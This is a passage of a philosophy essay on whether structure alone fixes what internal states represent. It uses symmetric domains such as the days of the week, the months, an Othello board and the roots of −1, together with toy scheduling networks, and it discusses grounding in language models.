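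Cummins's account of error might help the structuralist. On this account, error is a mismatch between what a representation is about on an occasion (its content) and what the system needs it to be about (its target, in a narrower sense than "target domain"). Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, illustrates this with a program she wrote to average five grades. Because of a mistake in a loop, it divided their sum by six, so for the grades 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71 it gave 63.2 instead of 75.8. Here the content was a sixth of the sum, and the target was the average.

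Cummins bases content on isomorphism and targets on the functions of the system's parts. As Johnson points out, this makes error a matter of misapplying a representation that is accurate in itself. A map of Michigan's Upper Peninsula doesn't become inaccurate when someone mistakes it for a map of Florida. A structuralist could likewise treat the bakery's network as a good model of the week in the wrong position. That description is fair, but it assumes that there is a right position. If the network's function determines that position, then which state goes with Saturday depends on something besides structure, which is all the critic claimed.

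### Two scheduling networks

Two networks that schedule appointments illustrate the dispute. Each takes the name of a day and a number n from 0 to 6, and prints the name of the day n days later, when the appointment falls. We number the days from Monday = 0, as before, and count modulo 7. In network A, the input layer turns day d into state s_d, the middle layers advance the state by n places, and the output layer turns s_i into the name of day i.

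Network B has the same middle layers as A, but its input layer turns day d into s_(d+1) and its output layer turns s_i into the name of day i − 1. The two changes cancel, because (d + 1) + n − 1 = d + n, so A and B both answer all 49 questions correctly. Network C has A's input layer and B's output layer.

| Network | State for "Monday" | State three days later | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
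| A | s0 | s3 | Thursday |
| B | s1 | s4 | Thursday |
| C | s0 | s3 | Wednesday |

It is hard to believe that B misrepresents the days. If the pattern s1 stood for Tuesday wherever it occurred, B would turn "Monday" into Tuesday, work out that three days later is Friday, and then print "Thursday" by a second mistake that makes up for the first. The two mistakes would cancel in every question, and an engineer who had built B without seeing A would find nothing to repair.

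The critic doesn't have to accept this. On Shea's account, s1 stands for Monday in B because it goes with Monday when B succeeds, so B doesn't misrepresent anything. But s1 then has different contents in the two networks, and a purely structural theory can't capture the difference, because the same seven assignments fit both. Those who think the interface supplies content reach the same verdict as Shea, because the input and output layers connect s1 to different words in A and B. Those who think invariants are enough can also describe these connections, but they see no further fact about what s1 represents. For those who think the content was never determinate, B misrepresents under one acceptable description but not under another, and neither description is the true one.

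The case is slightly harder if someone turns A into B overnight, because Shea thinks content depends partly on a system's history. He imagines a system that has learned to catch moving objects, until a change inside it makes its hand glance off them every time. Its task is still to catch them, however reliably it now deflects them, and we can explain its failure by saying that it misrepresents where they are going. But B still gives the answers that A's training reinforced, so its history gives us no reason to count those answers as failures. One might argue about whether s1 keeps its old content for the first few questions.

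All 49 of C's answers are a day early. If we ask for the day zero days after Monday, it prints "Sunday". But we can't tell from these answers which part of C is at fault. If we label the states as in A, the input layer is correct and the output layer decodes them incorrectly. If we label them as in B, the output layer is correct and the input layer maps "Monday" to the state for Sunday. We could repair C by replacing either the output layer, which gives us A, or the input layer, which gives us B.

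A second use of the states can break this tie. Shea discusses a creature, imagined by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, that seems to represent a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and benefits because it runs faster. If running is all that the creature does with this state, Shea thinks the state represents 30 feet. The state would need another use, such as reaching or throwing, to have a content that could conflict with this one. Suppose that C also has a component that blocks appointments whenever the state is s6, and that this correctly keeps Sundays free. Two of C's three connections now fit the labels of A, which is a good reason to think the error is in the output layer.

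However, the shift might never affect the output. If a network counts the days from one named day, d, to another, e, shifting both by one in the input layer doesn't change the answer, because (e + 1) − (d + 1) = e − d. A uniform shift causes a wrong answer only if some output depends on the particular day and no later processing reverses the shift.

### Natural properties as a tie-breaker

Someone who wants to avoid relying on use might look to the days themselves for a better assignment. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) answers the argument that almost any theory comes out true under some interpretation, which he traces back to Newman. He replies that some things are more eligible than others to be what our words refer to. Most collections of things are arbitrary, but a few follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are more eligible. Other things being equal, an interpretation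 is better if its referents are more eligible overall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes one way of measuring this. Some properties and relations are perfectly natural, and others are more natural the more briefly we can define them in terms of these. Green, for instance, is more natural than "green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then". *Lewisian naturalness* explains that this usually rules out rival interpretations that permute the referents of our words, because describing the permutation makes the definitions longer. The added length counts against swapping only Monday and Thursday, and against arranging seven coins into a week by listing pairs.

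Naturalness can't favour Monday over Tuesday if a shift that takes Monday to Tuesday preserves every natural relation. The shift then also preserves everything we can define from those relations using "and", "not" and "there is something such that". This is immediate for "and" and "not". If a definition requires that there is something related to Monday in a certain way, the shift takes that thing to something related to Tuesday in the same way. Monday and Tuesday therefore satisfy exactly the same definitions, whatever their length.

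Every assignment has the same total eligibility, even if Monday is more eligible than any other day, because each assignment uses all seven days exactly once, along with the same relation, "the day after". So Lewis's constraint doesn't distinguish between the assignments, even if real Mondays and Tuesdays differ in more than their place in the week and the shift therefore doesn't preserve everything natural. This isn't surprising, since Robert Williams (2007) derives the constraint from Lewis's general account of simplicity, and simplicity didn't distinguish between them either.

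Lewis might have accepted this indeterminacy. He describes a detective who introduces the names "Jack" and "Jill" together for an unknown pair of murderers, based on what each did and how they are related. If two candidates fit a name's description perfectly, he says, the name refers equally to both. He calls this indeterminacy moderate because the rival interpretations have much in common, and he thinks we shouldn't deny that it exists. The seven assignments of the week agree about every relation but disagree about every state, so their indeterminacy might not be moderate for the bakery driver's purposes.

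### Which theories have the gap?

The obvious reply to the critic is that few theories of representation rely on structure alone. Johnson's is an exception, since it holds that a mental state represents a state of affairs if and only if a structure-preserving mapping exists from one to the other. Much of her dissertation addresses the resulting "uniqueness problem", of which the weekdays are a clear case. Shea also relies on correlations and task functions, and Williams requires a correspondence to contribute to success. The symmetry of the week shows that such additions are necessary, as Shea and Williams already believed.

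Shea does allow structure to determine what some individual vehicles represent. An unlabelled dot on a map can stand for a particular place because of its position relative to London and other things on the map, and a new place cell could acquire a location from its links to other place cells. In these cases, some vehicles already have contents and serve as anchors. If we know which state stands for Monday, the relation "the day after" settles what the other six stand for. If we know only the distances round the circle, we also need a second day to rule out the reflection. With months, if the first anchor is January, the second can't be July, because the reflection that keeps January in place also keeps July in place.

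Adding use to structure doesn't remove all indeterminacy either, and Shea doesn't think it should. One of his examples is a system in the brain that judges either the colour or the motion of a display of dots, depending on the context. One component might represent that most of the dots are red, or that the display is red overall. Another might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots, or on the overall colour. Each reading of the first component goes with one reading of the second, much as we have to relabel the words and states of a network together. Shea accepts this indeterminacy because either pair of readings explains the system's choices. In the bakery's network, by contrast, only one of the seven assignments fits the days the shop is open.

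## The view that inputs and outputs fix the content

The bakery's network has a definite Saturday state because it sends a van to a shop that closes on Sundays. On the view that inputs and outputs fix content, this is the normal case. The seven ways of assigning days to states are equally good only while we consider the states in isolation. Once something connects a state to a particular day, only one assignment fits.

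### Pointing in a duplicated universe

In his 1959 book *Individuals*, P. F. Strawson gave a classic argument that description alone can't single out a thing. *Transcendental response* (2022), a teaching handout on Strawson, describes the composer Gustav Mahler as "the author of the Sixth Symphony", "the husband of Alma Mahler" and "the Austrian composer who died in 1911". However many descriptions we add, someone in another region of the universe might fit them all, with his own Alma and his own Sixth Symphony. But if the symphony is playing in the room, "the author of that music" picks out our Mahler, because the other one wrote the music playing somewhere else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains, Strawson concluded that a description can single something out only if it ultimately relates the thing to something we currently perceive.

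With the week, we can hope to distinguish the days by including more relations, such as which days offices are open. That strategy fails in the duplicated universe, because exchanging the two regions preserves every quality and every relation. The exchange is therefore an automorphism of even the richest structure anyone could describe.

Pointing succeeds because it starts from the speaker, who is in only one of the two regions. Pointing is a relation, and exchanging the regions preserves it, since a twin speaker in the other region points at the twin object. The universe viewed from outside is therefore still symmetrical, but each speaker can refer to one object and not the other. In the same way, a network with a camera aimed at a calendar responds to the days in its own region. So an anchor works only if we hold fixed the network at one end of it, with its actual connections.

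Pointing also leaves open what exactly is being pointed at. In the handout's example, the orchestra garbles Mahler's Sixth so badly that the sounds match a piece by another composer. "The author of that music" may still refer to Mahler if the speaker is thinking of the music as the Sixth Symphony, but then a description is helping to fix the reference. The camera raises a similar question, because s0 goes with both Mondays and the printed word "Monday". An anchor can settle that s0 goes with Monday and not Tuesday without settling whether it represents the day or the word.

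### Which anchors are enough

An anchor rules out every automorphism that moves the anchored item. There is a simple way to count the rest. If a domain has N automorphisms, and between them they can take an item to k different places, then exactly N/k of them leave the item where it is. (Each of the k places receives the item from equally many automorphisms, and one of those places is the item's own.)

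If the structure of the week includes only distances between days, N is 14 and k is 7, so the only automorphisms left after anchoring Monday are the identity and one reflection. That reflection moves every other day, so anchoring any second day rules it out. If the structure also includes "the day after", N is 7, and anchoring one day fixes all the others.

The month circle has 24 automorphisms. Fixing January leaves one reflection, which also keeps July in place, so fixing both months still leaves February interchangeable with December, March with November, and so on. Of the 66 possible pairs of months, the six opposite pairs each leave a reflection like this, while fixing any of the other 60 pairs also fixes all the remaining months.

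In addition modulo 12, the effect of fixing one number depends on which number it is. The four automorphisms multiply every number by 1, 5, 7 or 11. Multiplying by m leaves a number k unchanged exactly when (m − 1) × k is a multiple of 12. For k = 6, the four products are 0, 24, 36 and 60, which are all multiples of 12, so fixing 6 rules out none of the automorphisms. For k = 1, they are 0, 4, 6 and 10, so fixing 1 rules out all but multiplication by 1.

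| Numbers fixed | Multipliers still possible |
|---|---|
| 0, 6, or both | 1, 5, 7, 11 |
| 3 or 9 | 1, 5 |
| 2, 4, 8 or 10 | 1, 7 |
| All six even numbers | 1, 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 7 or 11 | 1 |

Fixing 3 and 4 together is enough because an automorphism that fixes both must also fix their difference, which is 1. But fixing all six even numbers still leaves 1 interchangeable with 7, 3 with 9, and 5 with 11. Six anchors can therefore fix less than a single anchor can, so it matters which anchors a system has.

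Countries and capitals need far more anchors. If "is the capital of" is the only relation, connecting one internal state to Paris also settles which state stands for France, but not which states stand for the other countries, so 100 countries would need 99 anchors.

However, information weaker than an anchor is sometimes enough. Suppose a traffic sensor shows only which two of the network's states correspond to the quiet weekend days, not which is Saturday and which is Sunday. If the structure includes "the day after", this determines which state represents each day, because the only shift that maps the weekend onto itself is the one that changes nothing. If the structure includes only distances, the reflection that swaps Saturday and Sunday is also possible, so only Wednesday's state is determined.

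### Sensors, images and words

So not every connection to the world breaks the tie. A light sensor that advances the ring network at each dawn connects it to the world, but dawn is much the same on a Monday as on a Tuesday, so the sensor helps the network count days without telling them apart. A sensor on the shop's shutters would provide an anchor, because the shutters stay down on Sundays. The van would too, because a trip on a Sunday fails.

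Images also help more in some domains than in others. Red and green look different, so pictures could fix which point on a circle of colours represents which colour. A photograph usually doesn't show whether it was taken on a Monday or a Tuesday unless it includes a calendar, and then it only adds the word for the day.

Whether words can serve as anchors is an old question. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings, never the things the words are about.

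Harnad's remedy was to connect symbols to sensory representations. He has estimated that only around a thousand words need their own connection, since dictionary definitions can supply the meanings of the rest. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that connecting symbols to sensory representations only moves the problem, because something still has to connect those representations to the world.

The grounding problem is whether the symbols are about anything at all, while the symmetry problem is which thing each symbol is about. The grounding problem can remain even when the symmetry problem is solved. If we treat the week as a list with a first and a last day, there is only one way to match seven symbols to it, but this doesn't mean that a program that shuffles seven symbols in a fixed order is about days. The dawn sensor might help with the grounding problem but not the symmetry problem.

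The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Harnad's worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place, although it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

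Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose that the castaways never detect the octopus. Even then, its messages seem to have no meaning except what the castaways find in them.

The octopus has an advantage over a language model with weekdays. If the castaways greet each other every morning with the name of the day, the octopus receives the signal for "Monday" on Mondays, which ties the signal to the day. A model trained on stored text doesn't encounter the words on the days they name, although a chatbot may receive today's date along with a question.

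### Links that pass through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can nevertheless represent the world. Referential grounding is their term for whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for it. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing, and it must have the function of carrying that information because evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so.

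The causal relation can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others. Language models likewise learn from text written by people who interact with the world. For selection, the paper relies mainly on training with human feedback, in which people reward true answers. Williams also discusses this training.

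In the weekday case, if people rate a model's answers to questions about dates, they will reward the correct answer "Sunday" for the first Moon landing, on 20 July 1969, and mark down "Saturday". These ratings select for states that help the model name the actual day, so a model whose answers are all a day early is wrong by the standard of its own training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say little about such ties. In a footnote they call worries about the determinacy of content misguided, because theories of content are scientific explanations and not metaphysics. That seems too quick, since the bakery driver's wasted trip needed explaining and the explanation depended on which state went with Saturday. But their two conditions do break the tie when training rewards a system for getting particular days right, and not just their order.

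On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, is a poor candidate because its training doesn't give its internal states the function of representing the world correctly. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions down into simple actions for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. RT-2's model was itself trained to turn images and instructions into robot actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a 2026 blog post that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are similar, in that some of their internal states persist through training because they help the robot bring about the right result.

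I am not sure that an anchor needs this much history.

If a state in a robot's language model keeps the robot away from the shop on Sundays, the state's effect helps to explain the robot's route, whether or not training produced that effect. Training history matters more when we want to say that the robot made a mistake by going to the shop on a Sunday.

Others doubt that text and human feedback are enough. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as a matter of degree and assess it by several criteria. One is that a system's internal states arose because they led to success at the task. They think language models fall short of this criterion for tasks in the world unless the models interact with the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's connection to the world merely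 derives from that of the people who rate its answers.

A connection to the world that a system gets from someone else can still determine which of several symmetric interpretations is correct. If someone who can see the sun sets a clock in a cellar, the clock shows the right time. Even if the clock understands nothing about time, it is clear which position of its hands corresponds to noon. Cojocariu's objection therefore bears more on whether the model's states have content of their own than on which day each would stand for.

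*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes a different objection. Many expressions have several possible interpretations, and the paper argues that a speaker's intentions are needed to settle which is correct, and that language models have no such intentions. The argument may be right about sentences, but it is less convincing about internal states, because a rat's place cells seem to represent particular places without anyone intending them to.

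### Is a causal link just more theory?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued more generally against relying on such links. In *Realism and Reason*, he describes realism as an empirical theory that explains, among other things, why using language helps people achieve their goals. But he argued that even an ideal theory, whose sentences are all true, doesn't determine what its words refer to. As with Asa and Beth, we can swap the referents and adjust the predicates to match.

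An obvious response is to add that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, because the word "causes" needs an interpretation too, and we can adjust that interpretation along with those of the other words.

Suppose that C(x, y) means that the arrival of day y causes the network to enter state x, and that a camera makes C(s0, Monday) true. If we shift the days by one, s0 should go with Tuesday, but C(s0, Tuesday) is false. To repair this, we can interpret "causes" as a new relation C*:

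C*(x, y) ↔ C(x, the day before y).

C*(s0, Tuesday) is true because the day before Tuesday is Monday. If an engineer writes a manual describing every causal link in the network, every statement in it is true under the shifted interpretation.

The usual reply is that the camera works whether or not anyone has written a manual. An acceptable interpretation has to assign to s0 the day that actually causes it, and making the sentence "Mondays cause s0" true is not enough. Lewis and other philosophers defended this reply, and Putnam accused them of begging the question.

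The reply seems right, at least for the weekdays. The puzzle was troubling because a shift leaves "the day after" unchanged. Once we include real causal links to particular days and hold the network fixed, the shifts no longer preserve the structure. Replacing C with C* makes them preserve it again, but only by using the sort of made-to-order relation that Newman used. Anyone who allows such a relation has no reason to reject the scrambled version of "the day after".

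It is still unclear which causes count. Mondays cause s0, but so does the light from the calendar, which is one reason theories of content use functions as well as causes. Putnam later directed his argument at indirect realism, the view that we perceive the world only through an intermediary. Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, holds that the argument gives causal theorists a reason to believe that we perceive things directly. If perception stopped at an intermediary, reference might stop there too.

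### When the tokens move with the states

In a network that handles only text, internal states connect to days only through tokens. The token "Monday" puts the network in s0, and this link exists whether or not anyone describes it. The link ties s0 to the token, but it ties s0 to a day only if the token already stands for one. Otherwise we can still shift tokens and states together, as in the relabelling argument.

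The board game Othello is an exact example. Coelho Mollo and Millière use Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from lists of moves alone, to argue that prediction can sometimes be enough for grounding. Experimenters found directions in its activation space that encode whether a square is empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent. When they changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

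Othello starts with two white discs on one diagonal of the four central squares and two black discs on the other. Rotating the board by 180 degrees preserves this arrangement, and so does reflecting it in either long diagonal. Including the identity, the board has four symmetries, each of which maps every legal game to a legal game. So if a network learns from random legal games, the move lists don't determine whether "a1" names the top left corner or the bottom right. Experimenters can find the network's states for a1 through their links to the token, but they know which corner it is only because they know how people label the board.

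Ordinary text is much less symmetrical. People write different things about Mondays and Saturdays, so exchanging the two words throughout would change the statistics of the text. This may rule out many assignments, perhaps all but one, but then the structure of the text is doing the work and not the interface. (Matching concepts by structure alone is a separate problem.)

Even a text without any symmetry may not determine when it is Monday. Samoa and American Samoa lie on opposite sides of the International Date Line. Their clocks show the same hour, but when it is Sunday in American Samoa, it is Monday in Samoa. People in both places could write the same sentences about going to work on Mondays and to church on Sundays. Two networks with the same starting weights would learn the same thing from those sentences, but to give the right day, each would need a clock or some other link to the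 place where it is used.

Lewis distinguishes two situations that help locate the disagreement. If we already have a language whose words refer to things, we can use those words to describe and anchor new terms. If we try to introduce every term at once, we have only descriptions that relate unknown terms to one another. Someone who regards a network's tokens as English words, with their history of use, places the network in the first situation, while someone who regards them as bare shapes places it in the second, where any symmetry of the tokens is also a symmetry of what they could mean.

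## The view that the content was never determinate

When every shift of the tokens and states fits equally well, we might conclude that we need more evidence, or that there is nothing more to find out. W. V. Quine, the philosopher most closely associated with the second conclusion, distinguished it from ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought that some questions about what a person believes have no answer, because nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing in their actual or potential behaviour, would decide them. On this view, once we know the ring network's states and the steps between them, there is no further fact about which state stands for Monday.

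### Quine's proxy functions

Quine argued in "Ontological Relativity" (1968) that reference is indeterminate everywhere. His argument uses proxy functions, which Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, explains with an example about London. A proxy function f pairs each object with an object, one to one. We reinterpret a name of x as a name of f(x), and we replace each predicate P or relation R with a new one, so that

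P*(f(x)) ↔ P(x), and R*(f(x), f(y)) ↔ R(x, y).

In the example, f takes London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. "London" now refers to Everest, and "is foggy" is true of the proxies of foggy things. "London is foggy" keeps its truth value because the two changes cancel, as with Asa and Beth. "Something is foggy" also keeps its truth value, because a foggy thing exists exactly when a proxy of one exists.

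Quine suggested reinterpreting words for each physical object as referring to its complement, meaning all of space and time outside it. We can't rule out this reinterpretation by asking a woman whether she means her dog or everything except her dog, because we can reinterpret her answer in the same way. Quine called the argument a "trivial proof".

The seven days have 5,040 permutations, and each of them can serve as a proxy function. Most require a scrambled relation in place of "the day after", as swapping only Monday and Thursday does. But if a is an automorphism,

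R*(a(x), a(y)) ↔ R(x, y) ↔ R(a(x), a(y)),

so R* is just R, and the predicates need no reinterpretation. This is true of only seven of the 5,040 permutations. The rest also come in groups of seven that agree about what "the day after" means, which makes 720 groups altogether. Quine's argument permits all 5,040 permutations, while the symmetry of the week permits only one group of seven.

Reynolds objects that the reinterpreted sentences are worse translations than the ordinary ones. Someone with strong evidence that Everest never existed could still agree that London is foggy, but not that the proxy of London is the proxy of a foggy thing. The reinterpreted sentence also lets us infer more, such as that London has a proxy.

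The extra inferences don't arise when we shift the days. "Tuesday is the day after Monday" becomes "Wednesday is the day after Tuesday", which doesn't mention a proxy function. In this respect the symmetric case is stronger than Quine's general argument, but only if we talk just about the order of the days. "Today is Monday" becomes "Today is Tuesday", and people agree to these two sentences on different days. To avoid this difference, we would have to reinterpret "today is" as well, and Reynolds's objection would apply again.

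### The two square roots of −1

Mathematics has a well-known symmetric case of its own. The number i is a square root of −1, and so is −i. Every complex number has the form a + bi, where a and b are real, and conjugation takes a + bi to a − bi. It clearly preserves addition. For multiplication, we can compare two products:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

(a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i

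The second product is the conjugate of the first, so conjugation preserves multiplication too. It also fixes every real number, because b is zero for a real number. Conjugation is therefore an automorphism of the complex numbers that fixes the reals and swaps i and −i. The only other automorphism that fixes the reals is the identity, because i must map to a square root of −1, and the only two are i and −i.

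If we use only addition, multiplication, real numbers and logical words, whatever we can truly say of i is also true of −i. By contrast, we can tell the two square roots of 2 apart, because √2 is the square of a real number and −√2 isn't. The Universe of Discourse's *Imaginary units, again* (2006) emphasises that no such test can separate the roots of −1, and that this is a theorem. Even an anchor for every real number doesn't distinguish i from −i.

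None of this hinders mathematicians, who even use the symmetry. Once they know that 1 + 2i solves x² − 2x + 5 = 0, they know that 1 − 2i does too. Physicists often describe an oscillation with e^(−iωt), while electrical engineers write e^(jωt), so the engineers' j corresponds to the physicists' −i. Both conventions give the right voltages. Errors arise when someone mixes them, much as network C goes wrong by combining the input layer of A with the output layer of B.

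Schwarz points out in *What i and -i could not be* that it is hard to see how the word "i" could pick out one of the square roots of −1, even for someone who believes in a special realm of numbers. He suggests that a realist about structures should read "i ≠ −i" as a general claim about everything with the structure of the complex numbers. Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, suggests that "i" works like a parameter in a proof, as when we say "let i be one of the two roots".

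The mathematician David Hilbert had already defended a similar freedom in geometry. He told Gottlob Frege that "the basic elements can be thought of in any way one likes" (quoted in Doherty and Dewhurst, *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, 2022). Frege thought this ruined Hilbert's theory, but it let Hilbert interpret points as pairs of real numbers and so prove that geometry is consistent if the theory of real numbers is.

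Doherty and Dewhurst reply on Hilbert's behalf that distinct things can share all their structural properties, so a structuralist doesn't have to say that i and −i are the same number. Button, in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, discusses another answer, James Ladyman's, that each root is the conjugate of the other but not of itself. The states of the ring also share all their structural properties, but each leads to a different state and none leads to itself, so we don't have to say that there is only one state, or only one day.

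The example shows that a science that studies only structure can do very well without determinate reference. Apart from structure, the roots of −1 don't differ in any way that could matter to algebra, whereas Mondays and Sundays differ in ways that matter to a bakery.

### What indeterminacy leaves

The symmetry doesn't imply that s0 has no content at all, though some philosophers draw that conclusion from cases like these. The ring still matches the structure of the week and not that of the year, and it still makes an error if it skips a state. Anyone who denies that s0 represents anything needs another argument, for example that a state can't represent a day without representing a particular one.

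A weaker conclusion is that s0 represents a day, but there is no fact about which. On this view, "s0 stands for Monday" isn't true, but calling it false suggests that s0 stands for some other day.

Hartry Field's theory of partial reference, developed in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), gives an answer. His example was Newton's word "mass". Newton thought that mass times velocity was momentum, and also that a body's mass was the same for every observer. In special relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. Relativistic mass times velocity is momentum, but relativistic mass varies with the observer. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give momentum. Field concluded that Newton's word partially referred to both quantities. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false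 on both, and otherwise neither. For example, "A brick has more mass than the feather lying beside it" is true because it is true on both readings.

Neither candidate fits everything Newton said, whereas seven candidates fit the ring perfectly, but the same rule applies in both cases. Logicians call it supervaluation. It makes "Exactly one state stands for Monday" and "s0 stands for Monday or it doesn't" true because they hold on every assignment, although "s0 stands for Monday" is neither true nor false. *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* (Leitgeb 2023) offers an alternative that allows for indeterminacy while keeping a classical concept of truth.

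We have to apply the method to whole assignments of days to states, not to one state at a time. Each of the seven states partially refers to each of the seven days, so choosing a day for every state independently would allow 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments. Only seven of them preserve the order of the week. The claim that s1 stands for the day after the one s0 stands for is true on those seven and false on most of the others. So a list of what each state partially refers to leaves out most of what the ring represents. Schwarz suggests that Kit Fine's "semantic relationism", which allows expressions to have relations of meaning that their individual meanings don't determine, might help with i and −i for a similar reason.

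Supervaluation is also easier to accept when the candidate referents overlap almost entirely. Smith and Brogaard discuss a glass whose exact boundary is unclear because of fingerprints and soap particles. Many slightly different objects are candidates for being the glass, but they share nearly all their parts, so it rarely matters which we mean. Monday and Tuesday share no parts, so a shopkeeper who is told only that a delivery will come on a day to which s0 partially refers won't know when to open.

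### Content as a gloss

A scientist might not need to choose among these conclusions. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that computational theories of the mind describe causal processes as mathematical ones. For instance, a theory of an adding device maps some of the device's physical states to the numbers being added and others to their sum. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents. A computational theory also has an "ecological component", which includes facts about the system's usual environment and explains why computing the mathematical function leads to success there.

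Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly is then a "gloss", an informal description that serves the theorist's purposes. In a frog, the same internal state correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. According to Egan, a theorist may choose among these depending on whether she wants to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or how its prey-catching mechanism works.

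We can describe the appointment network in this way. Its middle layers add n modulo 7, and the ecological component specifies which words lead to which states and when appointments fall. "s0 stands for Monday" is a gloss that makes the network easier to discuss. But the symmetry also affects the mathematical contents. We can map each state s_i to the number i + c, for any fixed c from 0 to 6, and adding n modulo 7 works in every case, because (i + c) + n = (i + n) + c. All seven mappings describe the same causal organisation, and Egan can accept this indeterminacy, since she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a specific vector.

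Egan doesn't conclude that talk of content is false. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) calls her position an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Once we adopt a gloss, s0 can stand for Monday only, and we can sort the network's runs into accurate and mistaken ones. The bakery's van made a mistake by the standard of a gloss that its owner has good reason to adopt.

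A commenter on Egan's summary objected that scientists already interpret a system when they call something a "prey-catching mechanism", so we can't separate the theory from the gloss. Egan replied that what scientists set out to explain involves representation, but the explanation needn't. This seems right for the van. We can describe the target as delivering bread when the shop is open, and then explain the wasted trip by the network's state, its effect on the van and the day of the week.

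Others think content has a larger role in explanation. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), a reply to Egan, argues that content is a genuine explanatory posit in some parts of neuroscience. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir suspects content and computation are harder to separate than she allows. Their dispute centers on logic gates.

In the weekday example, Egan's view is closer than it might seem to the view that inputs and outputs fix content. Both use the same links to words and days. They differ on whether those links give s0 a content or only make it convenient to assign one, and no experiment on the network would settle that.

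### Dennett's drinks machine

Daniel Dennett thought that only a system's function can make its content definite. In his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", he described a drinks machine, built in the United States, that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into that state, the state is an error. Then someone chooses the machine for use in Panama, where the quarter-balboa is the same size and weight. The state now indicates quarter-balboas, and a US quarter would cause an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett denied that there is any deeper fact about what the state means, and he said the same about people, whose functions ultimately come from natural selection.

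Suppose the bakery sells its network to a baker in a town where shops close on Fridays. The network keeps the van at home in s6, so the new owner starts it so that s6 falls on Fridays. After a year of successful deliveries, s6 stands for Friday as much as it ever stood for Sunday. On the first morning, its function may not settle which day it stands for, and if so, Dennett would say there is no fact of the matter. He could say the same about network A on the night someone turns it into B.

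On Dennett's view, the bare ring's content is indeterminate because the ring has no function that concerns one day more than another. That is no reason to doubt that the network in the original bakery had a Sunday state. Its function there settled that the state corresponded to Sunday and not Saturday, though perhaps not whether it represented Sunday or just a day when the shop is shut.

### Don't people mean Monday?

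Quine can agree, in a sense, that people who say "Monday" mean Monday and not Tuesday. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* describes a "disquotational" view on which it is more or less a matter of definition that our own word "Monday" refers to Monday, if Monday exists. On this view, other people's words refer to things only relative to some way of matching their words with ours. So we can't learn anything about s0 from the truth of "'Monday' refers to Monday", because s0 isn't one of our words.

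People's behavior is better evidence. Someone who says "See you on Monday" usually turns up on Monday. If a translator renders the French word *lundi* as "Tuesday" and translates everything else normally, her clients will miss their appointments. Quine judged translations by how smoothly people get on with each other, and hers is bad by that standard. She could repair it by reinterpreting "today", "turn up" and many other expressions, but that would take a proxy function, not just a symmetry of the week.

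In Daniel Defoe's novel, Robinson Crusoe keeps count of the days on his island and later finds that he has lost a day or two. His weeks always had seven days in the right order, but he was still wrong about which day was Sunday, because he had learned the word in England. Someone who grew up alone on an island and invented her own cycle of seven named days could lose count, but she couldn't be a day behind the English calendar, because her names never referred to English days. The objection is right about Crusoe, but the ring is more like the person who invented her own cycle.

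### Richer descriptions of the week

The indeterminacy might come from describing the week in too little detail. Dennett made a small crossword with two complete solutions and used it to argue that indeterminacy, although possible in principle, becomes very unlikely as constraints accumulate. Adding more states to a symmetric domain doesn't remove the indeterminacy, since a ring of a thousand identical states can be shifted in a thousand ways without changing its structure. But adding a small asymmetry often does. Given the relation "the day after", any property that belongs to some but not all days of the week rules out every shift except the identity. Because seven is prime, repeating any other shift takes each day to all the others, so a property that the shift preserves must belong to every day or none.

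Months allow more symmetries. "Begins a quarter of the year" is true of January, April, July and October, so it still allows four shifts. "Has 31 days" allows only the identity if we include the relation "the month after". If we include only distances between months, it also allows one reflection, which keeps April and October in place and swaps January with July. Adding that February is the shortest month rules out this reflection, because it would swap February with June.

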